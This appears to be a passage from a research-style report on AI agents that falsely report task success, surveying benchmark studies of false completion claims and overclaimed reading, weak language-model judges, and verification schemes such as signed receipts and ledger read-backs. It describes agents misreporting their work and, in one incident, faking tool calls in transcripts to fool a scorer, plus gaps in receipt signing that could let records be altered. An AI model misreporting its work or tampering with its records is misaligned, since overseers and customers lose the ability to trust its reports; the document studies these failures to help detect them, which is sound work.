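Execution grants control whether a refund goes out, but the customer usually learns the outcome from the agent. The agent might announce a $686 refund that the executor refused. Replit's agent made a false report about a real database, but one incident can't show how common such reports are. Researchers have since run agents through thousands of test tasks and compared the agents' reports with records kept by other software. The published rates of false reports range from 3% to 96%, partly because the studies divide by different totals.

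### 36% of failures, 6% of runs

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The agents used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, the benchmark compares the state of the simulated company's system with the state the task required. By this test, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

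Advani then sorted the failed runs by checking the agent's last message against two lists of phrases. A statement that a refund had been processed counted as a false success, while "I'm unable to apply that override" or a transfer to a human agent counted as an honest failure. Runs whose last message matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. Phrase matching is crude, but human annotators who labelled 200 of the runs agreed with it on 91.5% of them.

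The 616 false successes make up 35.6% of the failures but only 6.2% of all runs. The 35.6% estimates the chance that the agent claimed success on a task the shop knows has failed, and the 6.2% estimates the chance that a new customer's chat will end in a false success.

A shop that receives the message "refund made" needs to know what share of such claims are false. The paper doesn't report this. If nearly every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, the share would be about 7% (616 out of 8,762).

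The choice of total also affects comparisons between models. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. A model that rarely fails could have a high share of false successes among its failures and still mislead fewer customers than a model that fails often but usually reports the failure. The Qwen result is still striking because that model writes out its reasoning before it answers, giving it a chance to check its work. Advani found that the model tended to argue in its reasoning that the action should have worked, and then told the customer that it had.

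### The low rate in telecom

The rates differ sharply between the three kinds of customer service. The last column is approximate.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the company's records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the shared system and check its state, so if the agent falsely says it has repaired a connection, the customer can find out. Advani suggests that having a customer who can check may reduce false successes, but offers this only as a hypothesis because tau2-bench has one such domain, which produced just 15 false successes.

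The phrase lists might explain part of the gap. They include phrases about refunds, reservations and orders but none specific to phone service, so a false claim that the connection is fast again could be classed as ambiguous. But even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the rate would rise only to about 21%.

Transfers to human agents could matter more, because the lists count them as honest failures. If telecom agents routinely transfer customers they can't help, the rate of false success would be low whether or not the customer could check anything. A better test would run the same telecom tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the system and once with one who can't.

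### AppWorld's status field

Advani also looked for false success in AppWorld, where agents do chores in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. An AppWorld agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in the status field of a supervisor's database, and separate tests check the final state of the apps. Comparing the status with the test results therefore doesn't require interpreting the agent's wording.

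Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened, so Advani left them out. The other two sometimes wrote "fail". They left an explicit status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) the status was "success".

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all old now, so the percentage is a poor guide to current agents. But the problem with the two excluded designs could occur with any model. A "success" entry in a log doesn't show whether the agent would ever have written anything else.

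In the paper's appendix, the two designs that sometimes admitted failure wrote "success" 2,014 times in all. The appendix counts imply that about 71% of these claims were false, compared with perhaps 7% in tau2-bench. The older agents failed far more often, so they had more chances to make a false claim. An agent's claim of success is therefore much weaker evidence on tasks that the agent usually fails.

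False claims were most common on the easiest tasks, where they made up 88.2% of failures with a status, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. An agent that made a false claim had typically read a lot of data, such as a list of past payments, and then reported success without changing anything.

### Why language-model judges did badly

A common way to monitor agents is to give another language model the transcript and ask whether the agent completed the task. Advani tried this with five judge models and five prompts on about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge returned a verdict and a confidence level, which together determined the run's suspicion score.

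The study measures detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, counting a tie as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The best score from any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. Advani also gave three of the judges the full specification of what the agent should have done, which was more than the agent had received, but none of them scored above 0.64.

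This is probably because the judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. Four of the five judges did better without that message. Advani also compared the judges' scores for false successes and honestly reported failures. The agent had not completed the task in either case, so a judge that responded only to the outcome would have rated them about equally, for an AUROC near 0.5. The actual values were between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges usually rated the false successes higher.

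The AppWorld test of judges is less informative than Advani suggests. GPT-4o reached an AUROC of only 0.54, which Advani treats as another failure to detect false success. But half of the 200 test runs were false successes and the other half were admitted failures, so the right answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was always "no". Even a judge that answered this question perfectly would have scored about 0.5.

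### Classifiers for choosing which cases to review

Much simpler software did better than the judges on tau2-bench. Advani trained classifiers that count the words and word pairs in a run, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which tend to accompany a false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in the training data. Unlike the judges, the classifiers were trained on hundreds of runs with known outcomes, so part of their advantage comes from training on the same kind of data.

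That practice doesn't transfer well between domains. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored no higher than 0.71. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to 0.83. But someone has to establish what happened in each run before labelling it, so the shop would have to check its ledger before it could train the classifier.

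On AppWorld, a classifier that used the sequence of tool calls scored 0.95 at telling false claims of success from admitted failures. An operator can make that distinction by reading the status field. The operator's difficulty is telling false claims of success from true ones, which the AppWorld data did not test.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 chats, and about 70 end in a false success. If the tau2-bench classifier performed as well there as in the study, the shop could use it to flag the 100 most suspicious chats, and about 50 of them would be false successes. An employee could then find most of the false successes by looking up 100 orders instead of 1,000. But about 20 would remain among the 900 chats that nobody reviewed, and about half of the flagged customers would have received what the agent promised.

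Advani reports that when each flagged a tenth of its test runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of its runs but only about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect detector that flagged a tenth of the judge's runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. The classifier still has a clear lead on AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

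Such a classifier can't confirm an outcome, however high its AUROC, because it has no access to the ledger. Like the guardrail without access to earlier refunds, it treats two cases alike if its inputs are the same. A high score is a good reason to look up the order, but the customer may not have the money even when the score is low. Advani likewise calls the classifier a triage signal and recommends checking the system's state directly when the stakes are high.

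### OverclaimBench: claims about reading

Some work leaves no entry in any ledger. If a company asks an agent to review 240 documents and the agent reports that it has read them all, the documents look the same whether or not it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, which compares such reports with the transcript of the agent's tool calls.

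The experiment tested twelve models on five review tasks. The tasks included a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on 519 documents. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own products for this kind of work, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The files for each task fit within every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

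To measure which files an agent had read, Smyth and colleagues first identified the lines that occur in only one file. Their software then searched for those lines in the text that tool calls had returned to the agent or to any helper agents it had started. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared there. A file name in a directory listing was not enough. The test is lenient because an agent gets credit for a long file after receiving a single line of it.

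Runs that touched every file needed no further judgement. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the others. It received the agent's final message, the saved report, and a list of which files had and hadn't reached the agent, but not the transcript or the tool output. With that list, it only had to decide whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or claimed a complete review. It didn't have to work out what the agent had done, which is where the tau2-bench judges went wrong. The researchers collected eight verdicts on each incomplete run, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that its verdicts were correct.

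The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as code in the billing service that stored full card numbers. The table gives the verdicts and the share of planted defects that the agents failed to report.

| Verdict | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
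| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Altogether, 67.9% of the runs were incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete run misleading if it claims full coverage or doesn't mention the gap. By this definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs, had misleading reports. The rate among incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

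In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading even though they contained no false statements. For example, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had received text from only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 did much better in one of its proof reviews, where it said that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap.

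Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file, probably because they had not read all the code. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but anyone who read their reports knew that the review was incomplete.

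### How far the 80% figure extends

These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they made the sets of files large and interconnected partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce false claims. An agent that has to read only five files would probably make false claims much less often.

In another respect, the figure is too low because the study counts some partial reviews as complete. In one such run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proof files and said it had read them all, but only 57% of the measurable lines had reached it. Among all the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

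In a follow-up experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to delegate reading to helper agents in 600 runs and prohibited it in another 600. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of those that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. They conclude that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. That may be right, but misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to just over 30%, so a person who receives the reports would still be better off with delegation.

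### ThinkingBox and repeated success

ThinkingBox, a test environment for business tasks, applies the ledger check to every run. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out on arrival that the request was not recorded.

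The agent can change the simulated records only through its tools. When the conversation ends, ThinkingBox collects the records through separate functions that the agent can't reach, and compares them with the expected result. The agent can normally call its tools in any order, but it fails the task if it makes an unwanted extra change, such as altering another guest's booking after adding the quiet-room request to the right one. A language model judges only narrow questions of wording, such as whether the agent warned in its reply that the room wasn't guaranteed.

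Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. The best, GPT-5.4, completed 65.4% of its attempts. It succeeded at least once on 91.1% of the tasks, but all 20 times on only 25.3%. If every attempt had the same independent 65% chance of success, the model would be expected to succeed all 20 times on only about 0.02% of tasks (0.65²⁰). The model must therefore be reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. A shop that tested its refund agent once before launch, and confirmed the refund in the ledger, would not know whether the agent could issue refunds reliably.

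Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts and passed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts.

Neither publication gives a rate of false claims, but Microsoft sorts failed runs by their main cause. On average, 77.5% failed because of a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover, 12.1% because of a wrong change to the records, 7.9% because of an incomplete, contradictory or premature answer, and 2.5% because the agent never attempted a needed change. A run with any of these causes can also end in a false claim, so the 7.9% is not the rate of false success.

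Wrong changes are particularly hard for an agent to detect. If it refunds the wrong order, the tool call succeeds and the agent has no error to report. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended without an error after valid changes to the records, so the absence of an error is poor evidence that the agent finished the job.

### Reports in the middle of a task

Some runtimes use the model's own statements to decide whether to continue, so a false report can also end the work too early. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which the task required a customer's connection to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The model signalled that it was done when the connection had reached 27.5, and the runtime stopped.

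Wang and colleagues asked agents on tau2-bench to end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the system and checked its state. Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks usually left the tag out.

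GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 supplied the tag but usually got it wrong in the middle of the task. Their tags were correct at more than 90% of the checkpoints before they acted and at more than 87% after they finished, but at no more than 12% in between. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the readable but wrong mid-task tags understated progress by naming an earlier stage, and the rest claimed completion too soon.

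The newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were mostly accurate mid-task, but when the work was complete, they said so at only 48% to 64% of checkpoints. (The researchers had to remove extra formatting around GPT-6 Astra's tags before they could read them.) Failing to report finished work can also cost money, because an employee may reissue a refund that the agent wrongly reports as outstanding.

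In a separate test with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was as unfinished as before. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered more. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over. That is a reasonable reading of the word, but it could lead an agent to tell a customer that money is on its way when it isn't.

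An agent can complete a task but fail to report it correctly. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested models that control a simulated household robot and have to end each task with a report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B left the house in the required state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of the tasks. Doubao both achieved that state and reported it correctly in 37.1% of all tasks, but InternVL did both in only 17.4%, often because it ran out of steps before making a report.

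### Real coding sessions

Researchers designed the tasks in all of these experiments. Tang, Chen and colleagues, cited by Smyth and colleagues, give a rough indication from ordinary use. They analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment between developers and agents.

The 22.58% is a share of episodes, and a session may contain several episodes or none, so the share of sessions in which agents misreported their work can't be calculated without knowing how the episodes were distributed. The figure does show that inaccurate reports are a substantial part of what goes wrong when developers use coding agents, and that they also occur outside benchmarks.

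### Error and intent to deceive

An agent can make a false report without lying, because a lie requires believing the statement is false and intending to mislead. None of these studies needs to establish belief or intent. Advani compares the agent's claim with the state of the system, and Smyth and colleagues compare it with the transcript. The shop can likewise establish that a customer has no refund without knowing what the agent believed.

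Several of the results look more like error than deception. Most of the wrong mid-task tags understated the agent's progress, which an agent trying to appear successful would have little reason to do. Smyth and colleagues also asked a model to sign off a single defective proof. In some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and said it had checked the argument line by line. They think the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the text it was given.

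Training may also lead a model to make false claims without planning to deceive. If the people or programs that grade its answers can't check the work, "I read all 240 proofs" may earn a better grade than "I read 74". Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by its earlier model o3, and said it had reduced them by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

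OverclaimBench agents had their own tool calls in their context, so they had the information they needed for an accurate report. This supports the case for deception, but a model can also fail to use information in its context, as one did with the defective proof.

Stronger evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. According to Smyth and colleagues, agents that expected the scoring program to inspect their transcripts tried out ways to tamper with those transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. OverclaimBench relies on transcripts to determine what an agent read, so an agent that could add fake tool calls to its transcript could make a false report appear true.

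## Outcome labels and receipts signed by the agent's runtime

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the plant's control system sent the valve the command to close. The light didn't track the valve's actual position, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before they shut a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

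The light worked as designed, but the operators took "command sent" to mean "valve closed". They also had high temperature readings from the pipe behind the valve, caused by coolant flowing through it, but they attributed them to a smaller leak they already knew about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to have a direct indication of whether the valve was open, from either a position detector or a flow measurement in the discharge pipe.

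An agent's "refund made" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the model wrote a tool call, the runtime sent a request, the payment company accepted the request, or the refund appears in the ledger. Any status should therefore include its source and what that source observed. "The payment company's ledger showed a refund of $686 at 9:00 on Tuesday" is harder to misread than "status: refunded".

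### Five labels for an outcome

Five labels cover the sources a shop is likely to have. The table applies them to the claim that the customer received a refund.

| Label | Basis for the claim | Who could falsify it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-reported | The agent's own message | The model, or anyone whose text the model reads | Whether the agent requested a refund at all |
| Recorded by the runtime | The runtime's record of the request and the reply | Whoever controls the runtime, its log or its signing key | Whether the payment company did what the reply indicates |
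| Confirmed by the receiving service | A statement that comes directly from the payment company or carries its signature | The payment company | Whether an accepted request led to a posted refund |
| Independently verified | An entry in the payment ledger, read by a separate program | The payment company, or whoever controls that program | Whether the agent caused the entry, and whether the refund is later reversed |
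| Unknown | No source has settled the question | Anyone who can delete records can cause it | Whether the refund happened |

Like guardscope's "self-reported and unverified", these labels describe where a claim came from, not whether it is true. An auditor can use each label to see which parties must be honest and competent for the claim to hold. There are fewer such parties as the shop moves from the agent's message to the ledger.

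The payment company's reply usually reaches the shop through the runtime. If the payment company hasn't signed the reply, the runtime could have altered or invented it, so the shop can only label it "recorded by the runtime". To use the stronger label, the shop must ask the payment company through a separate channel or get a reply that the company has signed.

An unknown outcome needs its own label because software tends to record it as something else, such as "error". If the reply to a refund request is lost and the software records "error", an employee may assume the refund failed and pay the customer again. With the label "unknown", the employee would know to check the ledger first.

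### What published formats record

Several published formats for agent records include an outcome, but few identify who observed it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out what a system must do to control an agent's actions while the agent runs. A compliant system must produce a signed receipt for every action, containing the action, its context, the identities involved, the decision and the outcome, which Errico defines as "execution result, error details if failed".

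AARM doesn't require a receipt to record who observed the outcome. The system that signs the receipt might have taken the result from the payment company's reply, from the tool's return value or from its own attempt to send the request. AARM's compliance test for receipts checks that all the fields are present and that the signature is valid, so a receipt that wrongly records a refund as successful would pass.

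This gap is surprising because Errico elsewhere distinguishes a tool's output (the value it returns) from its effect (the change in the outside system) and calls the difference critical. The receipt would preserve that distinction if it had one field for the returned value and another for the confirmed effect, each with its source and time of observation.

Some authors have submitted draft receipt formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and a draft is not a standard. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) puts the result in a field called `outcome_claim`. The name makes clear that the field contains the executing system's own assertion, which a reader is supposed to compare with outside evidence where any exists. The draft's stated expiry date was October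 6, 2026.

Morrow and Sogomonian give an example that closely resembles the relief valve. An industrial control system receives a command to change its configuration, and the program that sent the command gets a confirmation of success. But a service that should restart with the new settings fails to do so. They argue that a receipt would close this gap if the executing system tied it to the step that checks the restart. Relying on a signed receipt for the dispatch of the command would repeat the operators' mistake.

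*The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) marks some information as asserted, but not the outcome. It puts the issuer's identity claims in a section called `receiptAsserted` and the result in `outcomeDerived`, with a status of either "executed" or "refused". If the reply to a refund request is lost, neither status fits. The receipt's timestamp is when the issuer recorded the outcome, which may be later than the refund.

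Another draft, *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), lets the caller add its signature to the agent's record of whether a call succeeded, so the signatures show who made the claim. An earlier version, IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026), allows readers to treat a receipt signed only by the agent differently from one signed by both parties. It also cautions that two signatures don't establish that the recorded execution was correct, that either party observed every field, or that the parties did not collude.

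*SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (IETF, 2026) reports that reviewers of a further draft objected in July 2026 to the phrase "real-world outcome" because it covered three claims that a reader must be able to reject separately. They include whether a named person authorised the exact action beforehand and what a downstream machine reported afterwards. In the shop example, a receipt could correctly record the supervisor's approval but still be wrong about the refund.

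### How NABAOS compares a reply with receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NABAOS, which uses receipts to check whether tools returned what an agent tells its user they returned. A zero-knowledge proof can show cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output. Basu objects that such a proof can take minutes and would be just as valid if the output reported a refund the model had made up.

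The runtime carries out each tool call and writes a receipt before passing the result to the model. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, selected facts such as names and prices, and the time. The runtime signs it with an HMAC, a code computed from the data and a secret key. The model never receives the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call the runtime didn't make.

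Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent whether order 2291 has had any refunds:

1. The runtime searches the refund records and finds two entries.
2. It writes and stores a receipt with a result count of 2.
3. It gives the model the search results and the receipt's identifier, but not the full receipt.
4. The model replies that there were three refunds. It tags the statement as direct tool output and cites the receipt.
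5. A separate program looks up the receipt, verifies its signature and compares the numbers. It finds 2 in the receipt and 3 in the reply, so it flags the statement.

If the model had cited a receipt that did not exist, the lookup in the last step would have failed. It would also fail for the July 2026 agents that faked tool calls in their transcripts, if they couldn't access the key or the stored receipts.

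The tags separate claims by kind, using categories Basu adapts from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy's theory of the sources of knowledge. "The customer wrote twice" can come directly from a tool, while "the customer is annoyed" is an inference from what she wrote. NABAOS also has tags for comparisons, outside sources, statements that nothing was found, and claims with no evidence. NABAOS checks only that the facts behind an inference appear in a receipt.

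The model has to supply the tags itself. Basu found that Claude did so about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%. NABAOS treats a reply without tags as having no evidence. A model could also tag every inference as direct tool output, but the program could still catch a wrong count because it can compare numbers without the tags.

### What the detection rates show

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 written scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 contained a correct reply and 1,200 contained an error inserted for the test, with 200 errors of each kind.

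| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a price | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NABAOS flagged 4% of the correct replies and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best of the other methods, a classifier that looks for suspicious features in the text, detected 68% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct replies. This supports Basu's main argument that a record of what a tool returned is better evidence than the wording of the reply.

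The exact figures deserve less confidence. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their six rates, which is 87.2%. Also, none of the six percentages corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200. They might be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't describe any.

NABAOS missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, which is also odd. Basu describes this check as a simple receipt lookup, which should catch all of them. The paper does not explain the misses, but the program may have failed to recognise some claims in the text and so never looked for their receipts.

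Inserted errors are also simpler than real ones. Changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" creates a contradiction that a program can detect by comparing the two numbers. If an agent refunds the wrong order but accurately describes the tool's reply, there is no contradiction, and the receipt would be valid. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler and calls the test a first step.

### The count that the signature leaves out

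Basu's printed formula computes a receipt's HMAC signature from five items: the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the input hash, the output hash and the time. It leaves out the result count and the selected facts that NABAOS uses to check names and prices. The formula therefore does not support Basu's claim that changing the result count would invalidate the signature.

Under that formula, someone who could edit the stored receipts could change the count for order 2291 from 2 to 3 without invalidating the signature, and the checking program would then accept the agent's false statement. The model can't make this change in Basu's design because it has no access to the stored receipts, so the flaw matters mainly for later audits and for runtimes where the agent can write files.

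The simplest fix is to sign every field. An auditor could also work around the flaw if the shop had kept the tool's original output. The output's hash is signed, so the auditor could confirm that the output was unchanged and recount the refunds. The software may already sign more than the formula shows, but the paper omits the link to its code.

Deleting a receipt would be harder to detect than altering one. Each receipt has its own signature and a random identifier, but the printed format has no sequence number or link to the previous receipt. Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only, linked by hashes, and digitally signed so that outsiders can verify entries. Links matter especially when a refund was denied but paid anyway, because anyone who wanted to hide the payment would remove its receipt rather than alter it.

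### A trusted runtime and a shared key

An HMAC uses the same secret key to create a signature and to check it. The shop would have to share the key for an outside auditor to verify its receipts, and the auditor could then forge receipts too. Otherwise, the auditor has to trust the shop's claim that the signatures are valid. Sirkkavaara allows HMAC receipts as one option and notes that only someone with the key can check them.

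A public-key signature, like the one on an execution grant, avoids this problem. Morrow and Sogomonian add that readers should get the public key through a channel that the executing system doesn't control. Otherwise, a compromised runtime could supply a new key that matches its forged receipts.

The runtime can sign a false statement with either kind of signature. The shop could program its runtime to write a receipt for every refund the agent requests, whether or not the runtime sends the request, and each signature would be valid. A bug could have the same effect.

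A shop that worries only about its model's mistakes can reasonably trust its own runtime, and Basu designed NABAOS for that situation. The customer and the payment company have less reason to trust the shop's runtime. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, says that when one side keeps the only record, disputes become "my-log-versus-your-log".

NABAOS rates replies on five trust levels, the highest of which is "Fully Verified". In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims at that level were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned bad data. But the name overstates what the check establishes. If the refund tool returned "accepted" and the payment failed overnight, "your refund was accepted" would still be rated "Fully Verified". The right label on the scale above is "recorded by the runtime".

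Sometimes the runtime can't write receipts because the agent uses tools that another company runs. NABAOS then uses outside checks instead, such as opening every web page that the agent cites or repeating its calculations. These checks take 200 to 500 milliseconds, and a page may be temporarily unavailable or have changed since the agent opened it. When these checks work, the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own account or on a record from its runtime.

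### Tying a claim to its evidence

An agent can cite a genuine receipt for a claim that the receipt doesn't support. Suppose the agent tells a customer that order 2291 has been refunded and cites a receipt from another chat, in which it refunded order 2219. The runtime did make that call, and the receipt's signature is valid. An auditor who checks that the receipt is genuine but not that it matches the claim would accept the statement.

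*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) addresses this problem by binding the claim to its evidence. The receipt records the exact positions of the claim in the agent's answer and of the supporting passage in the source, along with the source's version and a hash of the ordered events that led to the answer. A second hash covers all of these parts, so the receipt no longer matches if someone moves the evidence to another claim, run or source version.

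Their checker detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions (99.6%) in a test. With ordinary logging, where a citation is stored next to a separate execution log, only 18% of the substitutions that moved evidence to a different claim were exposed. Giving the citation and the log the same run number raised this to 23%, and binding them together raised it to 99%.

Binding does not show that the passage supports the claim, so Hu and colleagues check support separately. The simplest version of this check accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. Under that rule, "the refund of $686 was posted" would pass with the evidence "the refund of $686 was not posted", because the evidence contains every word of the claim. In one test, their checker rejected all 144 receipts with altered structure but accepted all 16 claims that misused the source's words.

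A stricter check looks for conflicting numbers, names and negations. On 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages, it accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims, while the word-overlap rule accepted 32.3%. The rate rose to 9.4% on kinds of wording that weren't used to develop the check. For refunds, the shop can avoid most of this difficulty by comparing fields instead of sentences, because order numbers and amounts can be checked for an exact match.

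Hu and colleagues also assume a trusted recorder. If the runtime logs a false event, the hashes will preserve it. The method makes a claim traceable to a particular record, but someone still has to check that record against the payment ledger.

### Reading the result back from the ledger

The most direct way to verify a refund is to look it up in the payment company's records. After the runtime sends the request, a separate program asks the payment company for the refunds on the order and compares them with what the shop intended. This program should have its own password that lets it read the ledger but not issue refunds. It should check the order number, amount, currency and recipient, and also count the entries, since one correct refund doesn't rule out a duplicate.

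The agent should not do this check itself. If it has a tool for looking up refunds and tells the customer "I checked, and the refund is there", the shop has only another claim from the agent. The runtime's record of the lookup would be better evidence, but it would still come from the runtime.

The program must also read a record that the agent can't write. Many shops keep a "refunded" field in their own order database, and an agent may have permission to fill it in. Reading that field back would only repeat the agent's report. The agent can request a refund but can't write the entry in the payment ledger, which appears only when the payment company posts the money.

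A matching entry doesn't prove that the agent's request caused it. A clerk might have refunded the same $686 by hand, as happened at 10:05 in the earlier example. If the runtime includes a unique reference in its request and the payment company copies it into the ledger, the program can tell the two refunds apart. The idempotency key that prevents duplicate payments can often serve as this reference.

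Many effects take time to appear. The payment company might accept a refund within a second, post it overnight and need several days to get it to the customer's bank. A program that reads the ledger after one minute would find nothing, but it would be wrong to label the outcome "no refund". The shop should keep the label "unknown" and read the ledger again until the refund appears or the company's normal processing time has passed. If the refund is still missing then, an employee should investigate before anyone sends another request.

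Some services answer queries from a copy of their records that lags behind the original. If the payment company does this, the program could miss a refund that the company has already posted. If the company also states how recent the copy is, the shop can say, for example, that no refund appeared in records complete up to 9:00.

Effects can also be partial. If the shop asks for 40 refunds in one batch and the payment company posts 37, a single status of "success" or "failure" would be wrong, so each refund needs its own label. An action with several effects also needs a label for each one. If a return should refund the customer, put the coffee machine back in stock and cancel the warranty, the payment ledger can verify only the refund.

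A verified outcome may change later. For example, the customer's bank could send the money back because she has closed her account. The earlier reading was correct at the time, so the shop should keep it and add a new entry. AARM has a similar rule for actions that the system suspends because it lacks information. When someone resolves the case or time runs out, the system must issue a follow-up receipt with the final decision.

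Some actions have no ledger to check. A mail server can confirm that it handed over an email, but neither the sender nor the server can confirm that anyone read it. For a document review, the best evidence may be the runtime's record of which text the model received. In such cases, the strongest label the evidence supports is lower on the scale, and the shop should use that label rather than a higher one.

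### Verifying that a denied refund did not happen

A completed refund leaves an entry that a program can find, but a denied refund should leave none. As with the kernel records in the guardscope study, an empty search result is evidence that no refund happened only if the source would have recorded one. A claim that no refund happened must also include the time period it covers, because a refund that is absent on Monday can still appear on Tuesday.

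AARM requires that a denied action has no effect on the target system. Errico tests this by configuring a rule, submitting an action that breaks it, and verifying that the action doesn't run and that the system writes a denial receipt. The test is sensible, but it covers only one route at one moment. It provides no evidence that a later denial will be enforced, and the receipt for that denial will come from the same system whose enforcement is in question. A Vaara receipt with the status "refused" has the same limitation, and it contains no result for an auditor to check against other evidence.

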